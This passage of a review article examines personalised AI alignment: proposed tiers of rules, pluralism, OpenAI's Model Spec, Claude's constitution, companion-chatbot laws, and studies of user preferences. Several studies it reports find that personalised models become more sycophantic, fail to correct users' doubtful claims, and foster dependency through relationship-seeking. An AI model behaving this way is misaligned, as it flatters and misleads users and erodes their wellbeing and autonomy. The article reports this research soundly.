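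A provider could also accept the request but attach a requirement. The preprint suggests, for example, that a personalised model might still have to present several viewpoints on contentious topics such as whether cannabis should be legal. Enforcing this rule strictly would defeat the request, since an assistant that gives both sides every time is not partisan. If the assistant could comply by adding one sentence to the end of each answer, the rule would probably change very little. A workable version might let the assistant argue its side but require it to state facts accurately and to give the best opposing case whenever the user asks. Someone would still have to decide which opposing views are worth including, and personalisation was supposed to avoid that question of whose values count.

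### Where the tiers give way

Kirk and colleagues concede in the preprint that they have no principle for deciding which tier content belongs in, beyond placing illegal content in the top one. They compare this with British legislators' trouble with "legal but harmful" content in the Online Safety Bill. The article sketches how Kant, Rawls, Mill, Sandel and Habermas might approach the matter and leaves the details for later. Mill's harm principle, for instance, would permit any personalisation that harms nobody else. But that does little to settle the case of the partisan assistant, because people disagree about whether a slightly more divided society counts as a harm to others.

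Putting national law at the top of the hierarchy also has a drawback: in a country that bans criticism of the government, the ban would take precedence over the wishes of every company and user. The article mentions supranational rights frameworks as another source of legal limits, but it doesn't explain which prevails when they conflict with national law.

Openly released models are a more practical problem. Anyone with the skill and computing power can download one, retrain it and run it privately without following the developer's optional rules. The preprint acknowledges this, using Meta's LLaMA as its example, and admits that the scheme relies on companies acting in good faith or on regulators forcing them to comply. The top tier has the same problem, because the model provider is also supposed to enforce the legal restrictions. The law still applies to the person running the model, but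 a court can act only after someone discovers a violation.

Dependency is a deeper problem for the tiers, which sort types of response into allowed and forbidden. A person can become dependent on an assistant even if every answer was lawful, within company policy and exactly what they asked for, because the harm lies in the pattern over months. A rule requiring the model to encourage a lonely user to call a friend, for instance, can address that pattern, while a ban on content cannot.

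It is also unclear how much control users have over the third tier. According to the preprint, users must decide their own preferences, but they decide very little if the system infers those preferences from their behaviour.

### Consensus and pluralism

Developers can reject a single set of values without fitting a model to each person. According to Kirk and colleagues, Michiel Bakker and others at DeepMind built a system in 2022 that reads several people's opinions on a moral or political question and writes a statement they might all accept. The system predicts how much each person would like each candidate statement, then ranks the candidates using a social welfare function, a rule for combining individual scores into one.

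The rule for combining people's scores can change which statement is chosen. Suppose three residents score two statements about a new road, giving statement X 9, 9 and 1, and statement Y 6, 6 and 5. X has the higher average, at 6.3 against 5.7, but Y is better for the least satisfied person, whose score is 5 rather than 1. Neither rule is neutral, so a developer who adopts consensus still makes a value judgement in choosing the formula.

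In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and others distinguished three ways for a model to reflect many views. An *Overton* pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers to a question. A *steerable* model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would, so if 70% of a country favours legal cannabis, about 70% of the model's answers do too. Personalised alignment is close to steerable pluralism with the user doing the steering. The preprint's requirement to present several viewpoints is Overton pluralism applied to selected topics.

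These approaches conflict less than they seem to. A town deciding on a road needs one answer that everyone can live with, and personalised assistants that told each resident they were right would make agreement harder. A couple planning their wedding can follow their own preferences without a national consensus. Kirk and colleagues similarly write that a user can have a cultural reference point and still want balanced answers. The techniques also overlap, because Bakker's system has to model individual preferences before it can combine them. Personalisation is most doubtful on questions that a person will help to decide for others, such as how to vote.

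### Today's bounds

OpenAI's public rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), closely resemble the tiers. They give every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule, and only OpenAI can change a *system* rule. *Developer* instructions come next, then *user* instructions, then *guidelines*, which are weak defaults. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers still act within OpenAI's limits, and users within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

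The main difference from the academic proposal is that the top-level rules, called root rules, come only from OpenAI's own document and its detailed policies. These rules prohibit the model from breaking the law, but they also include prohibitions that OpenAI chose itself, so the legal and company tiers merge into one text written by OpenAI.

The 2025 version treats implicit and explicit signals differently, which partly answers the doubt about inferred preferences. A user's history can be enough to override a guideline, such as the one against swearing, but the user has to ask before the model overrides a user-level default. Objectivity on contested questions is one of these defaults, so a model may turn partisan on request but not because it has guessed how someone votes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version also lets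 the model take a side when asked. The user who wants a small-state assistant could probably have one. OpenAI also promises that in ChatGPT "customization, personalization, and localization" will never override anything above a guideline, except to comply with the law. Read literally, this would stop users from changing the objectivity default in their settings. The promise makes more sense as a limit on what ChatGPT does without being asked, though the wording is ambiguous.

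On dependency, the 2025 rules are stricter than the tiers suggest. A root rule forbids the model from engaging in any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human contact. A lonely adult who wants an assistant to be their only friend can't switch the rule off, so OpenAI has in effect removed one lawful preference from the user's control. The rules describe intended behaviour, however, and Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the 2026 version.

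Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic stresses that the document explains the reasons behind its aims, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. *Claude's Constitution* has a similar place in the hierarchy. It is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and other guidance is meant to be consistent with it. But it covers only the mainline, general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. An organisational bound can therefore vary between two products of the same company.

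Legislators have also begun to use requirements. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires regular reminders to users of any age that they are not talking to a person. The preprint's top tier contained only bans on types of content, whereas these reminders are compulsory even when the conversation is harmless, and are aimed at how long people talk to a chatbot and what they believe it to be.

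## Tests of the arguments in data and products (2024 to 2026)

When the personalisation article came out in April 2024, there was little direct evidence on how much users disagree about models, or on how personalised models affect their users. Kirk, Röttger and others had just collected data on the first question for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave, then held up to six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

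Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to the profile of the person who gave it. Nobody told participants what a good answer was, so PRISM follows the descriptive approach.

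The survey answers complicate the case for fitting models to people's values, because many people want this and many others hardly care. Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, and gave these traits average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They gave value alignment an average of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The value alignment scores roughly followed a bell curve, so about one person in three gave a score below 28 or above 80.

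The ranking of the models also depended on who was asked and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones. Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people produced very noisy rankings.

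They then simulated a panel that picks one model for everybody. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that served the population badly, and all-male panels tended to choose worse for everyone else. In the US, however, panels of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better on average for the whole sample than representative panels did, but worse for non-white participants.

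Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four answers shown, compared with 25% if participants had chosen at random. A developer who made it the default would still have gone against more than half of the choices. This is good evidence against a single default, but it does not show that personalising helps, because no model in the study was personalised. Some of the disagreement may also be within people instead of between them, and personalisation cannot match a preference that changes from one question to the next. In a follow-up experiment reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 69% of the time.

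### Predicting a person from a profile

A company that wants to personalise a model for a new user may know little more than the user's age, gender and location. Röttger worked on two studies of how well such traits predict individual behaviour. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added raters' demographic groups to a model that predicted how individual raters would label toxic comments, but its predictions did not significantly improve. The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. Women might on average rate a comment as more toxic than men do, but knowing that a rater is a woman might still barely improve a guess about her rating.

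Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a larger test with a newer model. They trained Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. When the training data included other ratings by the same person, adding that person's age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, but adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, the four demographic details made almost no difference.

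Most of the gain from demographics came from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, because the model was using the traits to identify individual raters. There was little or no gain for raters who shared a common profile.

A company that infers opinions from a few demographic traits will therefore often be wrong about the individual, as the 2024 warning about profiling suggests. The more accurate method needs a record of each person's judgements, which makes the privacy problem worse. However, all the raters were in the US, and the study left out religion and political views, which might predict opinions better. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions more than IDs did. These results are consistent with the regional differences in PRISM, since groups can differ on average while their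 members remain hard to predict.

### A blind test of personalised models

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test of whether people prefer a model fitted to them. In September 2025, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model. The second had extra training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings but also adapted to each participant, by placing a short string of numbers learned for that person (U_i in the formula for personalised alignment) before each prompt. The fourth was a generic model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

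| Model | Favourite after the opening answer | Rating compared with the generic model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the individual's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic, with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the gain came from training on a diverse group's ratings, and fitting the model to the individual added only 1.5 points. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more for a hypothetical weekly subscription to the individual model than to the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled model than the generic one. The benefit of individual fitting is real but small for a method that requires a store of personal ratings. The individual ratings were two years old, and newer or more numerous ones might have helped more.

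The poor result for written descriptions is harder to interpret because the models using them gave shorter answers, and participants liked longer ones. Most of the penalty disappeared once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. They also used small open models and simple prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the memory features of leading commercial assistants.

As a side effect of the extra training, an AI grader scored the two models about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also rated them more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with both traits. The comparison included the pooled model, so individual fitting cannot explain the change. Training on people's immediate approval is the likelier cause.

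Any benefit from personalisation may also be smaller for people who reveal little about themselves. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised conversation, expressive users preferred answers that took their profile into account 63% of the time, but users who gave little feedback preferred them only about 38% of the time.

### Does a model that knows the user agree more?

The 2024 article predicted that personalised models would reinforce what users already believe. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested a version of this prediction on nine models by adding an invented user profile to some prompts. Another AI model then compared the answers given with and without the profile. A score of 50% means the profile made no difference.

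On personal advice questions from Reddit, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so the models became warmer and challenged the user more. Where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault, profiles again made the answers warmer but did not change how the models assigned blame. In debates, by contrast, when the user stated agreement or disagreement with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

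Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect depends on whether the model acts as an adviser or as a peer. Their longer debates are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Over ten rounds, a profile alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often. The model did so more often only when its opponent also argued from invented personal experience, which changes the argument as well as the amount of personal information. The percentages also show only how often a difference appeared, so a very slight difference counts as much as a large one.

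In a larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim, and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Placing a profile that matched the user just before the message raised this failure rate by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate, so the cause seems to be relevant personal information and not simply a longer prompt.

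Both studies used invented people, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 US college students. When models received a memory profile distilled from these conversations, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Political explanations moved towards a student's views only if the model could infer them. The sample is small, but the results agree with those of the synthetic tests. The wide spread between models in both studies also suggests that developers can add memory without making models much more sycophantic.

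Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether the problem came from the ratings. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. The 59% figure is close to the 60% in the invented example of the religious user, a mild preference that training could amplify. But agreement was often the right response, because many of the users' claims were true.

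A model can also pay too little attention to its user. In *CURATe*, Alberts (2024) gave ten leading models of the time safety-relevant facts about a user and later asked for recommendations. Even models with high harmlessness ratings made suggestions that were obviously dangerous for that user. Telling a model to consider safety-critical facts helped considerably, but a general instruction to be helpful and harmless did not. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the results show that ignoring the user by default also has risks.

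### Persuasion

Personalisation could also make a model better at changing people's beliefs, but it had only a small effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The study tested how far 19 models could shift the opinions of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Leading commercial models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic prompt.

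Other results are less reassuring. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of persuasion and physiological signals, reviews earlier work in which messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones, and in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Beating humans doesn't by itself show how much that information helped. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues isolates its effect and is far larger, so it deserves more weight on political persuasion. But its conversations averaged nine minutes, and an assistant that someone had confided in for a year might have more information to use.

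### Attachment and dependency

Kirk, Christopher Summerfield and others have argued that alignment research should study the relationship between user and model in its own right. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether such a relationship supports a person's autonomy, competence and ties to others while their preferences change along with it. This is a difficulty for personalised alignment, because a model that changes its user's preferences may fit them closely partly as a result of that change.

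Kirk and colleagues tested this in trials with 3,534 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it showed personality, claimed feelings and tried to build a bond. Separately, they varied whether the model could see the participant's earlier conversations.

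On 100-point scales, relationship-seeking models raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points and interest in future AI companionship by a similar amount. People also found these models more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month, and the models brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health. About 23% of participants showed, in their questionnaire answers, that they came to want the model more while liking it less. The researchers call this pattern a signal of dependency, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a more distant one.

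Memory had much smaller effects. People noticed it, and it made the model seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious, but it didn't detectably change their wellbeing or how much they enjoyed the conversations.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, made personalisation the main variable and found a similar result. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of their answers to a long survey, or had no personal information. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed. Personalisation did not significantly affect how close they felt, how much they reported confiding, or whether they accepted impossible suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues list the 2024 article among works that assume personalisation has strong psychological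 effects, and argue that such assumptions need testing.

The criticism is fair, but the study doesn't rule out the risk. It was designed to detect moderate effects, five days is a short time for a habit to form, and exploratory analyses found that disclosure of personal details grew faster among people with the memory version. Personalisation can also lead to attachment indirectly. *PRISM-X* found that training on users' ratings made models act more like friends, and relationship-seeking is what increased attachment in the four-week trial.

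None of these experiments measured polarisation, which would require following many people with differently personalised assistants and checking whether they still share any common ground. They also didn't measure fraud, effects on jobs, or whether people with disabilities and speakers of neglected dialects get better service. The closest they came to measuring environmental harm was a count of text processed. In *PRISM-X*, the written descriptions took 17 to 58 times as much input as the learned strings.

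### Assistants, agents and companions

According to Kirk and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people now use personalised AI services, which typically add information about the user to the model's instructions. Some of this information comes from outside the chat. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can draw on a person's search history, and Meta's AI app on their activity on Facebook and Instagram. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that infer preferences from such implicit signals at 52.5 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 74.2 for methods that ask users directly.

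In 2026, companies extended personalisation from answers to actions. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). People are willing to try a personal agent, but these numbers don't measure how well it serves them. The experiments above tested conversation, not spending, so they didn't test whether a sycophantic agent would make a bad purchase that a sycophantic chatbot would only praise.

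Kirk and colleagues had cited Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, as an example of both companionship and unhealthy attachment. Futurism (October 2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits show that families blamed the product and suggest that attachment to a chatbot can be dangerous for some young people, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether personalisation played a part. The bankruptcy may also have had other causes. A third of the UK adults in the four-week trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion services.

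The bankruptcy is firmer evidence on privacy. TechSpot (November 2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that the states objected to treating the conversations as an asset. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million. Character.AI (December 2026) stated in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. If the court approves the sale, adults' conversations will go to a company they never chose to share them with.
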